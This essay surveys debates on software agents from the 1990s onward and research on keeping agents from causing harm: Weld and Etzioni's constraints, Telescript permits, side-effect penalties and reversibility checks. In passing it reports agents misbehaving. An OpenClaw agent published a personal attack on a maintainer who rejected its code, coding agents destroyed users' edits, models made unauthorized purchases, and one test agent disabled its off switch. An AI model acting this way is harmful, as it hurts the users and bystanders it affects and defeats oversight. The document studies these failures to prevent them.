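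Shneiderman would have agreed that a person must be responsible, but he thought people accept responsibility because they can predict and control what the software does. A learning agent makes that harder. If it declines an important invitation because the user declined five similar ones, neither the programmer nor the user chose that action. Maes could answer that the user had set the do-it threshold. That is a fair reason to hold the user responsible when the likely mistakes are small, but a weaker one when the user could not have foreseen a serious mistake.

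Shneiderman ended by pleading with researchers to stop arguing about which system was friendlier and to measure real people doing real tasks. Neither he nor Maes presented a controlled comparison of an agent with direct manipulation on the same tasks. His laboratory had shown that people found information faster with its sliders than by typing questions in plain English, but a system that answers questions differs from one that learns a user's habits. The Kasbah trial had no comparison group that traded by hand. The debates therefore clarified each side's claims, but they could not show which approach saved more time or led to fewer mistakes.

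### Friedman and Nissenbaum on user autonomy

Batya Friedman, a computer scientist at Colby College, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Princeton, approached the question from ethics. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed adding user autonomy to the qualities by which researchers already judged agents, such as competence, efficiency and reliability. They defined autonomy as people's ability to set goals and pursue them by their own decisions, which is different from directing every step. A person who gladly leaves car repairs to a mechanic can still be fully autonomous, while a person who controls every detail of a program may be unable to make it do what they want.

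In their framework, a system can support or undermine autonomy in four ways, one of which is through its capability. A video-conferencing workstation of the time had no simple switch to turn off the microphone, so users could not easily get a moment's privacy. A meeting agent would have a similar fault if it gave people no way to keep an afternoon free.

Complexity can have the same effect. A system may offer the right function but require so many steps or so much training that people cannot realistically use it. Direct manipulation can therefore also leave people unable to do what they want, which supports Maes's complaint about adding ever more sliders and buttons.

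The most obvious problem with agents was that users could not see how they worked. A mail filter might perform very well without showing why it deleted one message or overlooked another. Friedman and Nissenbaum credited agent researchers with offering explanations based on past cases, as Maes's agents did, but did not think this was enough. Users who know that an agent recommended the same thing last month still cannot tell whether its reasoning matches their own principles.

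The criticism applies especially to Maes's method, because her agents were designed to keep individual examples and never turn them into general rules that they could show the user. They could show the five closest cases and perhaps the weights, but the user would have to guess the rest.

Finally, a system can mislead people about what it does. If the packaging overstates what the software can do, buyers will make plans that depend on abilities it lacks. Norman had worried about the same thing.

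Friedman and Nissenbaum did not think that more user autonomy was always better. Designers may have to restrict users who are malicious or show poor judgement. A standard interface limits personal choice but saves people from relearning each machine. Friedman and Nissenbaum did not rank these considerations or say how much autonomy a given convenience was worth. Their framework is useful for finding the fault in a particular design, whether or not it includes an agent.

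### Where the two debaters have moved

Other researchers soon tried to combine the two approaches. Horvitz (1999), at Microsoft, looked for ways to join automated services with direct manipulation and warned against using complicated reasoning software to patch a fundamentally poor design.

Shneiderman later argued that designers do not have to choose between automation and human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) criticized a widely used 1978 scale with ten levels, from full human control to full automation. On this scale, any increase in automation means a loss of control. He admitted that his own textbook had repeated this idea. He proposed measuring automation and human control separately, so that a design could score highly on both.

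Shneiderman thought that complex tasks which people do not yet understand well usually needed high levels of both human control and automation. He acknowledged that designs for these tasks were still at the research frontier. He did not want both in every system, since an airbag has to work without waiting for a human decision, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves.

Both automation and human control could go too far. Boeing's designers gave the 737 MAX an automatic system that they believed could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Aircraft rightly limit pilots' control by preventing them from engaging reverse thrust until sensors show that the plane is on the ground.

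Whether high automation is compatible with high control depends on what the person is supposed to control. Shneiderman's successful examples included lifts and cameras, whose users feel in charge because they choose the floor or the picture. Maes had made a similar point about her mechanic, whom she told what to fix but not how to fix it.

The conflict is harder to avoid when the user cares about the details. An agent that asks about each of 20 invitations saves little work, but one that answers them all without asking may decline the wrong meeting. The agent could reduce the conflict by drafting all 20 replies and showing them on one screen. The user would still have to read them all properly, but could then change two and send the rest.

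Maes has remained an optimist but has become more critical of the people who build agents. *Wired*'s Reece Rogers, who spoke to her in January 2025, reports in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* that she was as hopeful as ever about personal automation. But she called engineers "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact, and thought their recklessness could bring on another AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse.

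Maes said the systems were optimized as engineering and "not at all optimized for human-design issues". Agents were still easy to trick and fell back on biased assumptions, she said, while users trusted answers they should have doubted. Shneiderman had made a similar complaint in 1997, when he said the organizers of an agents conference had refused to include the supervision of agents as a topic.

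## Lanier's case that agents diminish the people who use them

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called the whole idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil" in his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation*. A good enough agent would have satisfied most critics, but Lanier objected to any supposedly autonomous program that people deal with in ways that matter, such as one that chooses their news. It infuriated him that some readers thought he was only complaining that agents weren't good enough yet.

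### Five steps from deference to self-limitation

Lanier argued that an agent differs from an ordinary filter only in the psychology of its user. Suppose two people run almost identical programs that pick articles from a newspaper. One of them takes responsibility for understanding the program and editing what it does, so that person has a tool. The other trusts the program to know best and therefore has an agent. Lanier thought this attitude would change the second person in five steps:

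1. The person defers to the program because it is supposed to be smart and autonomous.
2. The person begins to think of the program as being like a person, as children do with teddy bears.
3. The person begins to think of himself or herself as being like the program.
4. A computer, unlike a teddy bear, is made of ideas, so the person keeps to the categories and procedures it contains without noticing the loss. Lanier's example was music shrinking to what MIDI, a digital format for notes, can record.
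5. An agent makes this worse because it contains a model of its user, and the person unconsciously keeps to behaviour that fits the model.

A music agent might sort its user's taste into jazz, rock and classical. Eventually the user stops looking for music between those categories, and the agent's recommendations seem to get better.

As evidence, Lanier told readers to watch somebody using the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, especially its agent features. He said they would see people contorting themselves to take simple notes and favouring tasks that fitted a database. By contrast, he praised Eudora, the mail program that Maes's group had used with Maxims, because it encouraged people to be smart and autonomous.

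Lanier called agents "wrong" as well as "evil" because he thought they spoiled the feedback that designers need. In his view, people can tell when a tool is bad, but they make allowances for an agent. He added in *My Problem with Agents*, a piece for *Wired*, that programmers liked to call a program autonomous because its quirks were then acceptable.

### Advertisers, bottlenecks and cartoons

Lanier dealt with his practical objections briefly, since believers in agents could always answer them by imagining a better agent. These objections deserve more attention than he gave them, because they do not depend on his claims about users' psychology.

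Lanier argued that if people see the world through agents, advertising will become the art of controlling agents, whether by bribery or by hacking. He also described a softer method, in which "counter-agent agencies" would learn how agents worked and design offers to attract them, as flowers attract bees. Ordinary people would lack this knowledge, so agents would overlook them. He found this tolerable when the agent was choosing a singer, but not when it was shopping for medicine or a child's education.

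Lanier also expected agents to narrow what people saw. Agents are small programs, and he thought they would have much more in common with one another than people do. Each would work from a self-reinforcing "cartoon" of its user. An agent might classify a user's interest in Balinese ritual as travel and offer a travel game show. A user who then saw only travel shows would have little chance to reveal the mistake.

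John Seely Brown, Xerox's chief scientist, and Paul Duguid describe real cases of biased software in *Agents and Angels*, a chapter of their book *The Social Life of Information*. Publishers had paid Amazon for some of its book endorsements, and American Airlines had subtly weighted a flight-search system towards its own flights. The companies running the software already had an interest in the results, so no outsider had to bribe or hack it. A customer who got a poor recommendation could not easily tell whether the agent was faulty or rigged.

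Battelle (2026) notes in *The AI Debate* that United Airlines has since joined Amazon in barring AI agents from making purchases on its site. He dismisses the companies' talk of safety and privacy and thinks they are fighting over who owns the customer. He doubts the bans will last. If the bans end, sellers will have good reason to try to attract the agents instead.

### Three limits on computers

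Lanier proposed three principles to prevent the confusion he saw in agents. He said people should treat computers only as "fancy conduits" that bring people together. They should never treat information as real on its own, because it has meaning only when people use it. And they should never believe that a software model can represent a person.

Lanier compared these principles to the limits American government places on itself. The phrase "the pursuit of happiness" refers to a part of life that the law leaves undefined, and he wanted computers to leave it undefined too. He argued that people who accept a theory of what they are can never find out what they might have been without it, so they can never test the theory.

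The ban on models of people is too broad if it covers every use of them. A program can predict which films someone will enjoy using a model that captures only part of that person. Lanier's warning applies when the user or the designer forgets that the model is incomplete.

### How Maes and Negroponte answered

Maes debated Lanier on the "Brain Tennis" pages of HotWired, *Wired*'s website. In a later interview with Edge, John Brockman's online magazine, she offered to anticipate his objections.

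Maes defended the word "agent", arguing that it warns people they are delegating. A travel agent knows something about a customer's preferences but may not book the trip the customer would have booked. She therefore expected the word to keep people alert, whereas Lanier expected it to make them defer. Neither had tested how users reacted to it.

Maes also said that most of her laboratory's agents had no face or character, and that designers could decide separately whether to give an agent either one. This only partly answers Lanier, because his account starts with the belief that a program is smart, and a plain list of recommendations can also encourage that belief.

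She conceded much of the argument that agents could narrow their users. She paraphrased the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that every extension of ourselves is also an amputation, and gave the pocket calculator as an example. She was happy to get worse at checking whether there was milk in the fridge, but she saw news as different because an agent that kept supplying the same kind of article could give its reader "tunnel vision".

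Her group had built a personalized newspaper in two versions. One selected articles for the reader, while the other showed the entire newspaper and highlighted the articles that the agent predicted would interest the reader. With the second version, readers could still come across something unexpected and see which articles the agent had not chosen. This is a good answer to Lanier's worry about cartoons, at least for a newspaper. But highlighting saves less work than selection, and the web is too large for anyone to page through.

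Maes's other answer was collaborative filtering, the method behind both Firefly and her restaurant recommender. The software had no information about food itself and relied entirely on diners with similar tastes. Maes liked brains and kidneys, which she said some Americans would find disgusting, and the system could lead her to others who liked them without a programmer having to invent a category for such people. This brought her close to Lanier's first principle, since the computer served as a conduit between people.

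Lanier and Maes still disagreed strongly about what to build. Lanier thought the real work of the information age was designing good interfaces, and he pointed to the Macintosh, which had made existing functions clear. Maes did not think better interfaces would be enough, and she told Shneiderman the same.

Nicholas Negroponte, who had called agents the "unequivocal" future of computing, was harsher. According to Lanier, Negroponte thought it "irresponsible" to present the argument in public because it could mislead people. That objection does not show where the argument fails. Negroponte also shared Maes's hope that agents would be a social equalizer. Lanier replied that truly disadvantaged people need food and shelter, and he doubted that an agent would empower even the middle class.

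### Tasks that need social judgement

Brown and Duguid called themselves great admirers of agents, but they complained that enthusiasts redescribed human tasks as information processing and then concluded that software could do them.

Shopping is less like information processing than it appears. The anthropologist Jean Lave studied supermarket shoppers who set out with lists and afterwards explained their choices in terms of best buys and lowest prices. While they shopped, however, they kept changing their goals and preferences. They were partly finding out what they wanted by shopping, and an agent sent with the list would have missed what they discovered.

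Delegation to people also depends on what Brown and Duguid called "sympathetic disobedience". Nobody can write instructions for every circumstance, so a good assistant has to judge when to depart from them. Some online investors found that the software carried out their orders exactly as given when too few people were trading, although a sensible human broker would have held off. Brown and Duguid thought people learned such judgement by living and working with others.

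The same applies to negotiation, in which people often give up a point they could win to preserve a relationship. In experiments at IBM and MIT, trading bots showed no such restraint. They fought fierce price wars and drove human suppliers out of the market.

Software now has more discretion than Brown and Duguid expected. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes giving a coding agent high-level guidance and letting it write all the code. But an agent with more discretion does not necessarily show more restraint. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent running on the OpenClaw platform, which then researched him and published a personal attack on its blog. The agent's owner later told him anonymously that it had acted with little oversight.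 Brown and Duguid had warned of autonomous agents that are not accountable for their actions and owners who may be accountable but lack control.

They recommended building software that complements people. They wrote that a cash machine should supply our money, not spend it for us. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan argue similarly that too much current AI research aims to automate work and too little aims to help people and AI work together.

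Douglas Rushkoff, a writer on digital culture, was more worried about the distance between users and the effects of their actions. In *Will Software Agents Rob Us Of Our Identities*, Rushkoff (1998) observed that people on the telephone deal with each other directly, while someone who sends an agent stays behind. He compared a program that learns its user's taste in films to a camera that steals the soul of the person it photographs. While Lanier feared that an agent's picture of its user would be too crude, Rushkoff feared that the agent would anticipate people's tastes better than they could, a problem that improving the model would only make worse. His evidence was a feeling of unease, but his point about distance fits the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh well.

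### The missing step in Lanier's argument

The weakest step in Lanier's argument is the claim that users who see the computer as a person will come to see themselves as computers. He called this "unavoidable psychological algebra" but gave no evidence for it. His own comparison to a teddy bear weakens the claim, because a child who treats a teddy bear as a person does not come to see himself or herself as a teddy bear. Lanier did say that a computer, unlike a teddy bear, is made of ideas, but he used this difference to explain a later step in the argument, why people adopt the computer's categories.

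People can adopt those categories for simpler reasons. Lanier observed that many people arrange their lives to improve the credit ratings that databases calculate. They do this because they want loans, and they need not think that the database resembles a person or that they resemble it. A Newton owner might likewise change how he took notes because the machine handled other kinds of notes badly.

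The outcome Lanier feared is more plausible than his explanation of it, but it is less specific to agents. His own example of MIDI shows this, because MIDI is a format rather than an agent. Evidence that people defer to automated advice or lose skills would support parts of his case, but it would not show that they had come to think of themselves as machines.

Lanier made a related argument about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. If judges begin to fail, the machine may have become smarter or the judges may have become "stupider", and Lanier thought no experiment of this kind could show which had happened. A single result cannot, but a researcher could also test the same judges with an older program. If they still caught it easily, a smarter machine would be the better explanation for their failure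 with the newer one.

### Whether an editable agent is still an agent

Lanier anticipated the obvious remedy of letting users see and edit what the agent does. He said this would satisfy him completely but would also "murder" the agent by leaving no room for autonomy. By this reasoning, a program diminishes its users unless they can see inside it, in which case it is just another tool.

The dilemma is convincing for a simple mail filter, whose rules determine what happens to each message, but much weaker for current agents. According to Second Thoughts, developers can change an agent by adjusting a prompt, while the model underneath it consists of trillions of "mysterious numeric weights". Someone can read and rewrite an agent's instructions and check a log of its actions, but the agent will still have chosen many of the steps itself. Its autonomy is also more than something the user imagines,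 since the attack on Shambaugh appeared on the web regardless of what he or the owner believed about the program.

Lanier could fairly reply that reading a prompt doesn't let a user understand the program, since the weights remain obscure. A useful log may not exist either. Guillaud (2026) writes in *Qui pilote les agents ?* that agents still lack the record of their orders and decisions needed to make them accountable.

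People may also choose not to look at a program's code. Second Thoughts describes how its author connected a set of personal tools to Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and many other services, mostly over one weekend, without needing to read the code. Under Lanier's definition, that choice makes the program an agent. Yet the author does not seem diminished, and was attempting a project that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. The author did have decades of programming experience, though, which a beginner would not.

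### Lanier's position in 2025 and 2026

Lanier, who now works at Microsoft, still holds much of his original view. In an April 2025 interview on the podcast The Creative Process, he said that people are "very prone to becoming more computer-like". His example was now social media, whose users, he said, become dumb in the way that suits the algorithms. He treated this as obvious to anyone.

Lanier has become friendlier to the technology. Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports a lecture in which he described AI as "a collaboration of humans", because language models draw on text that people wrote. He said he was "kind of down with" the tool and was criticizing the culture and economics around it. Boran's *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (2026) relates Lanier's view that anyone who opens the "black box"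 of a model will find people inside, in the form of their data and work. This extends his old principle that computers are conduits between people.

His position on autonomy has changed more. In 1995 he denied that agents were autonomous, and accepted that his objections would be moot if they really were autonomous and perhaps even conscious. IT Brief UK's *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (2026) covers his debate with Ben Goertzel, head of the AI company SingularityNET. In the debate, Lanier said that some human has to be responsible for what an AI does, however autonomous it is. Goertzel answered that recognizing an AI as an autonomous agent is a choice, and that the old rules will not work forever.

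Lanier's newer claim is easier to defend because it does not depend on the five steps or the dilemma about editing. However, it does not settle which human should be held responsible for the agent. In Shambaugh's case, the candidates included the owner, the developers of OpenClaw and the company that trained the underlying model.

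## The case for building limits into the agent

Some engineers wanted agents that would avoid certain kinds of damage even when nobody was watching. Lanier wanted to hold a person responsible for an agent, but that does not restore files the agent has deleted. Norman's safeguards have a similar weakness, because a record or a permission request helps only if the user pays attention to it.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, worked out how limits might be built into a planning agent such as their softbot. They took their title from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots must protect people from harm before they obey orders. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe.

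Their own examples were more mundane than Asimov's. A robot told to fill a pothole fills it, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. The softbot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files. Both agents obey their orders, so preventing such harm requires an agent that rejects some ways of carrying out an order, and sometimes the order itself.

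Engineers could make an agent consider harm in more ambitious ways. The agent could score every possible outcome and search for the best plan, but in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. It could prove that each action was harmless before taking it, but such proofs required too much computation. Engineers could also tune a simpler agent by hand, but they would have to retune it for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni settled for two kinds of constraint that an ordinary planner could check quickly. They presented these constraints as an illustration of the technical problems and did not claim that they were the right way to define harm.

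### Conditions the agent must not disturb

The stricter constraint, dont-disturb, protects a condition that no action may make false if it held at the start. Call the condition *C*, the state of the world when the agent receives its order *W*<sub>0</sub>, and the state after its *j*th action *W<sub>j</sub>*. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every action in it,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta, \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

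The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", and θ fills in a particular object, such as a file name. In words, if the condition held for a file when the agent started, it must still hold for that file after every step.

The agent does not have to fix violations that existed before it started. Suppose the constraint is that nobody else can read the files of a user called Gore. If others can already read one of Gore's files when the agent starts, the agent can leave it that way, but it may not expose any more of them.

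Dont-disturb constraints never conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. If a user protected both "the door is open" and "the door is shut", the agent would have to leave the door as it found it. Rules that require a particular state of the world, by contrast, can contradict one another, and for standard rules of that kind no general procedure can always tell whether they do.

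### Checking a plan for harm

Weld and Etzioni proposed a test for the softbot's planner to run before adding a command to its chain. For each effect of the command and each constraint, the test determines when the effect would break the constraint.

Suppose the constraint is "P or Q" and the command makes P false. The constraint then holds only if Q is true, so the test returns "Q is false" as the circumstance to avoid. The test returns "false" if an effect has nothing to do with the constraint, meaning there is no conflict, and "true" if the effect always breaks the constraint.

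When the test finds a possible conflict, the planner has four options:

1. It can disavow the threat if the effect was already true at the start. Making Gore's readable file readable again changes nothing.
2. It can confront the threat if the harmful effect happens only in certain circumstances, by making sure that they do not arise. For example, moving a file into a folder may overwrite another file, but only if the folder already holds one with the same name. The planner can rename the file before moving it.
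3. It can evade the threat by letting the effect happen but making sure that the protected condition remains true for some other reason.
4. It can refuse to add the command and look for another way to reach the goal.

The softbot with the full disk shows how these options work. Its user wants it never to delete a file without a backup on tape, so the constraint says that each item must be "on tape or still a file":

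$$\text{dont-disturb}(\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file}))$$

The softbot considers adding the command `rm paper.tex`, which would delete the document paper.tex. Running it would also mean that paper.tex is no longer a file, so the test returns "paper.tex is not on tape" as the condition under which deletion would break the constraint.

The planner can't disavow the threat, because paper.tex exists at the start. It can't confront the threat either, because the command always deletes the file. It can evade the threat by adding the goal of having paper.tex on tape and finding a command that copies the file there before the deletion. If it has no way to archive the file, it must leave the deletion out of its plan.

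If the softbot refuses the command, it might still free enough space by compressing other files or deleting some that are already on tape. But if deleting unarchived files is the only way to get below 90 per cent, the softbot should not carry out the request.

Each test takes little computation. The amount is proportional to the number of consequences in the command's effects multiplied by the number of basic statements in the constraints. Deleting paper.tex has one relevant effect and the constraint contains two statements, so the planner makes only two comparisons.

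The total search time is harder to predict. Refusing a command may speed up the search by leaving fewer plans to consider. But the planner may also have to look much further for a safe plan, and in some cases it may never stop.

### Cleaning up afterwards

Some disturbances do no harm if the agent puts things right when it has finished. To search old mail, for instance, a softbot may have to uncompress the files first. The weaker constraint, restore, allows this as long as the agent compresses them again:

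$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta, \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta$$

Here *W<sub>n</sub>* is the state after the last action and *G* is the user's goal. A condition that held at the start must hold again at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. If the user asks for an uncompressed file, the softbot does not have to compress it again.

A dont-disturb constraint always overrides the user's goal, and the goal always overrides a restore constraint. The softbot would therefore give up on freeing disk space rather than delete an unarchived file, but it would leave a file uncompressed if that was the only way to achieve the user's goal.

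The planner first makes a safe plan for the goal and then adds whatever cleaning up it can. It also has to check that the cleaning doesn't make a new mess. For example, an agent that wipes crumbs off a kitchen counter may drop them on a clean floor, so it needs to catch them or sweep up afterwards. If the planner can't achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

Because the planner ignores tidiness at first, it may choose a method that leaves a permanent mess when a cleaner one was available. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this flaw but had not encountered it in the cases they studied. They thought most actions in software and kitchens were easy to reverse. For example, uncompressing a file can be reversed by compressing it again.

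### What the guarantee assumed

The method guarantees safety only if the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, is the only cause of change, and can predict every effect of its actions. Weld and Etzioni adopted these assumptions from the planning research of the time and ended their paper by asking how to weaken them.

Their own softbot did not satisfy the first one. It looked up the people called Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon because it did not know who worked there. A softbot might also not know whether paper.tex was on tape, or might rely on a record of a backup that had failed.

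Other people's actions cause a less obvious problem. Suppose a colleague saves a new chapter to the shared disk after the softbot has started work. The chapter did not exist as a file and was not on tape at the start, so the formula does not protect it. If the softbot then empties the folder, it can delete the only copy without breaking the constraint.

Somebody also has to think of each protected condition in advance. A softbot with only the tape constraint might free disk space by shutting down a mail server whose log was growing too fast. The planner would find no conflict, because nobody had listed mail service as a protected condition.

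Even so, the proposal was an advance on asking users to be careful. Users could state a rule once and have the planner apply it to every command, including commands they would never see. The proposal also exposed the assumptions the agent's safety depended on, so that other researchers could work on them.

### Guarding people from themselves

Asimov's law also forbids a robot from letting a person come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni called an agent "vigilant" if it stopped people from harming themselves, and noted that computers already did this in a primitive way when they asked users whether they really wanted to delete all their files.

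An extended version of each constraint could name the people it applied to. If a constraint named Sam, the agent would try to stop him from breaking it and would tidy up after him. If it named "everyone", the agent would do this for all users.

They doubted this would work well. The agent would not know what Sam was trying to achieve, so it might undo something he wanted. It would also have trouble telling when he had finished and might tidy up while he was still working. They expected users to find such an agent "extremely annoying". An agent with incomplete information might even neglect useful requests and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent.

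These doubts suggest that built-in limits should restrict the agent rather than its user. An instruction not to delete unarchived files meets that test because it restricts only the softbot. A vigilant softbot would restrict the user, and may do so because it has misread what the user wants. This would conflict with the user autonomy that Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted designers to protect.

Weld and Etzioni also left open how an agent should use resources that it can't put back. A cook making an omelette has to break eggs, for example, but shouldn't break more than necessary. An agent that had to use as few resources as possible might need to examine every plan to find the one that used the fewest, and Weld and Etzioni had set out to avoid such computationally demanding searches.

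### Limits set by the host machine

General Magic instead designed Telescript, its language for mobile agents, so that software on the receiving computer enforced the limits, because that computer had no reason to trust the constraints in a stranger's agent. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) explains how these limits, called permits, worked.

A permit could allow or forbid particular actions, such as travelling to another computer or creating more agents. It could also cap an agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and its spending in "teleclicks", Telescript's unit for computation and other services. An agent could not carry out a forbidden action, and the host destroyed any agent that exceeded a cap.

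The agent's owner, the operator of the network region and the place it visited could each set a permit. According to General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995), the lowest figure for each resource applied. Suppose the owner allowed an agent 60 minutes and 500 teleclicks, the region 20 minutes and 800 teleclicks, and the place 30 minutes and 100 teleclicks. The agent could last at most 20 minutes and spend at most 100 teleclicks. When it moved on, it would come under the next host's limits, but it could never exceed its owner's.

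A programmer could also give an agent a temporary permit stricter than its real ones. White's example was a shopping agent that waited at an online warehouse for a price to fall and limited itself to 90 per cent of its allotted time and computation. If it reached that limit, Telescript interrupted it instead of destroying it, so it could use the remaining 10 per cent to get home and report.

Permits also applied to copies. An agent could not give a new agent any power it lacked itself, and the two had to share the original agent's allowance. *Info on Telescript*, a post to a mailing list, called secure permits crucial because an agent might otherwise clone itself until the computer crashed. The Morris worm had overloaded computers with copies of itself in 1988, but it had broken in and so would not have had a permit.

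The host could enforce a permit without understanding the agent's plan or trusting its judgement. This is a considerable advantage over a constraint that works only if the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions. But a permit limited the agent's use of resources rather than the harm it could do. General Magic described the permit's main purpose as preventing programs from using more computing and communication resources than intended. An agent with permission to delete files could destroy paper.tex within a second without exceeding its budget.

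Stopping an agent can also cause problems. White imagined one that bought theatre tickets and then ordered roses for the same evening. If a host destroyed the agent after the first purchase, its owner might have paid for tickets without knowing. Telescript's emergency reserve was meant for an agent that ran short of time or money, and it would help only if the programmer had remembered to include it.

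### Side effects nobody listed

Researchers returned to the problem two decades later, when many were training agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that earn a higher numerical reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) cited Weld and Etzioni's paper as an earlier call for work on the subject. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. If the reward does not depend on the vase, the robot has no reason to go around it.

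A designer could penalize an agent for breaking a vase while it moves a box, but would then have to think of everything else in the room it might damage. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing the agent's overall impact on its surroundings instead. This raised the question of how to measure impact, since moving the box is itself a change.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) answered this with a measure called relative reachability, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. It penalizes an agent for making situations harder or impossible to reach, compared with a baseline in which the agent had not acted. If *x* is the current state and *b* the baseline state, the penalty is

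$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(b,s) - R(x,s),\, 0\big)$$

where *S* is the set of all possible states and *R* measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't.

A simple room might have only four possible states, with the box on the left or the right and the vase whole or broken. A robot that has done nothing can reach all four. If it moves the box carefully, it can still reach all four because it can move the box back, so the penalty is zero. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5, even if nobody has told it that vases are valuable.

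The choice of baseline matters a great deal once other people can change things. Weld and Etzioni could use the starting state as the baseline because they assumed that only the agent caused change. Without that assumption, this baseline could give an agent a reason to stop a diner from eating sushi, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt might then put it back, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

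Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed a related measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Their agent has a set of extra goals, which can be random, and estimates how well it could achieve each one. The measure penalizes an action by how much it changes these estimates compared with doing nothing. Breaking a vase changes them if any of the goals involves a whole vase. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty discourages the agent from acquiring abilities that its task does not require. In one small test, the penalty kept the agent from disabling its off switch.

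The early tests mostly used tiny grid worlds where researchers could calculate these quantities. Turner, Tadepalli and Neale Ratzlaff later obtained good results in larger simulated worlds. A real office is much harder because nobody can list all its possible states, and the penalties also apply to some harmless changes. Unless a designer adds it, they give no extra weight to the changes people would mind most. Weld and Etzioni's user, by contrast, could protect paper.tex by telling the agent to.

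### Language-model agents and irreversible actions

Agents built on language models have made the problem practical again, because they can call tools that delete records, send messages and spend money. Their users often leave out details. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes OpenAI's instructions for its models, says an agent should fill these in itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

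Several recent systems judge an action by whether anyone could reverse it. One of them, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), takes an approach similar to that of Weld and Etzioni's planner. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the change. A person has to describe in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed and how much would be lost.

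POLAR scores each step of the undo sequence from 0 to 1 and uses the lowest score for the whole sequence. An exact reversal scores close to 1 if the person who described it was confident. A step that loses something, such as a cancellation fee, scores lower. The tested version blocks the action if the sequence scores below 0.8. For example, if cancelling a booking scored 0.7, the agent could not make the booking, even if every other step scored 1.

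Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. The models completed more tasks with POLAR in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but both stronger models did worse. On retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so they show the restriction's drawbacks better than its benefits.

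That drawback may arise partly because POLAR replaces a badly scored action with a refusal, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner could archive a file before deleting it. *Parallax (2026)* proposes something closer to archiving, in which the system saves a copy of whatever an agent is about to overwrite or delete, so that it can reverse the damage even if every earlier check fails.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested how far a saved copy helps to undo an agent's actions. They sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes, from tools that only read information to those whose effects nobody can undo. A change counts as exactly reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the user can restore that state without anyone else's permission, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Saving a copy first can move a tool to a safer class, but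 only if the system confirms that the copy exists before the tool runs.

The ratings, which are still drafts, put 115 of the 203 tools that did more than read in the most dangerous class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 of the 148 ratings he finished checking, and he moved most of the others to a more dangerous class. Even the people who write descriptions of an agent's commands can disagree about those descriptions, which Weld and Etzioni had assumed were correct.

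The experiments also showed that undoing an agent's changes can destroy other people's work. Restoring an old copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what a colleague had written since. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, which would have satisfied a restore constraint even though the other person had lost work.

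Waghmare and Sufi had more success with a method that compared the versions and merged them. It preserved both people's work when they edited separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

### Training an agent to be careful

OpenAI has also tried to teach its models not to destroy users' work. Its coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made during the task. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the company therefore trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The training may have helped, though the model scored only slightly higher than its immediate predecessor on a test of avoiding destructive actions (0.76 versus 0.75). GPT-5-Codex had scored 0.66.

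An agent that avoids damage can also still fail at its task. In a deliberately difficult test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol 0.83 for not overwriting users' data, but only 0.44 for both protecting the data and completing the task correctly. The model often protected the data but got the task wrong.

The next generation did much better in a different test, which simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports destructive actions in 2.9 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-6 Astra. Sol's rate also dropped to zero with a policy telling it when to ask the user for confirmation. Purchases and other transactions were harder to control. Astra made unauthorized ones in 6.8 per cent of cases without the policy and 4.3 per cent with it.

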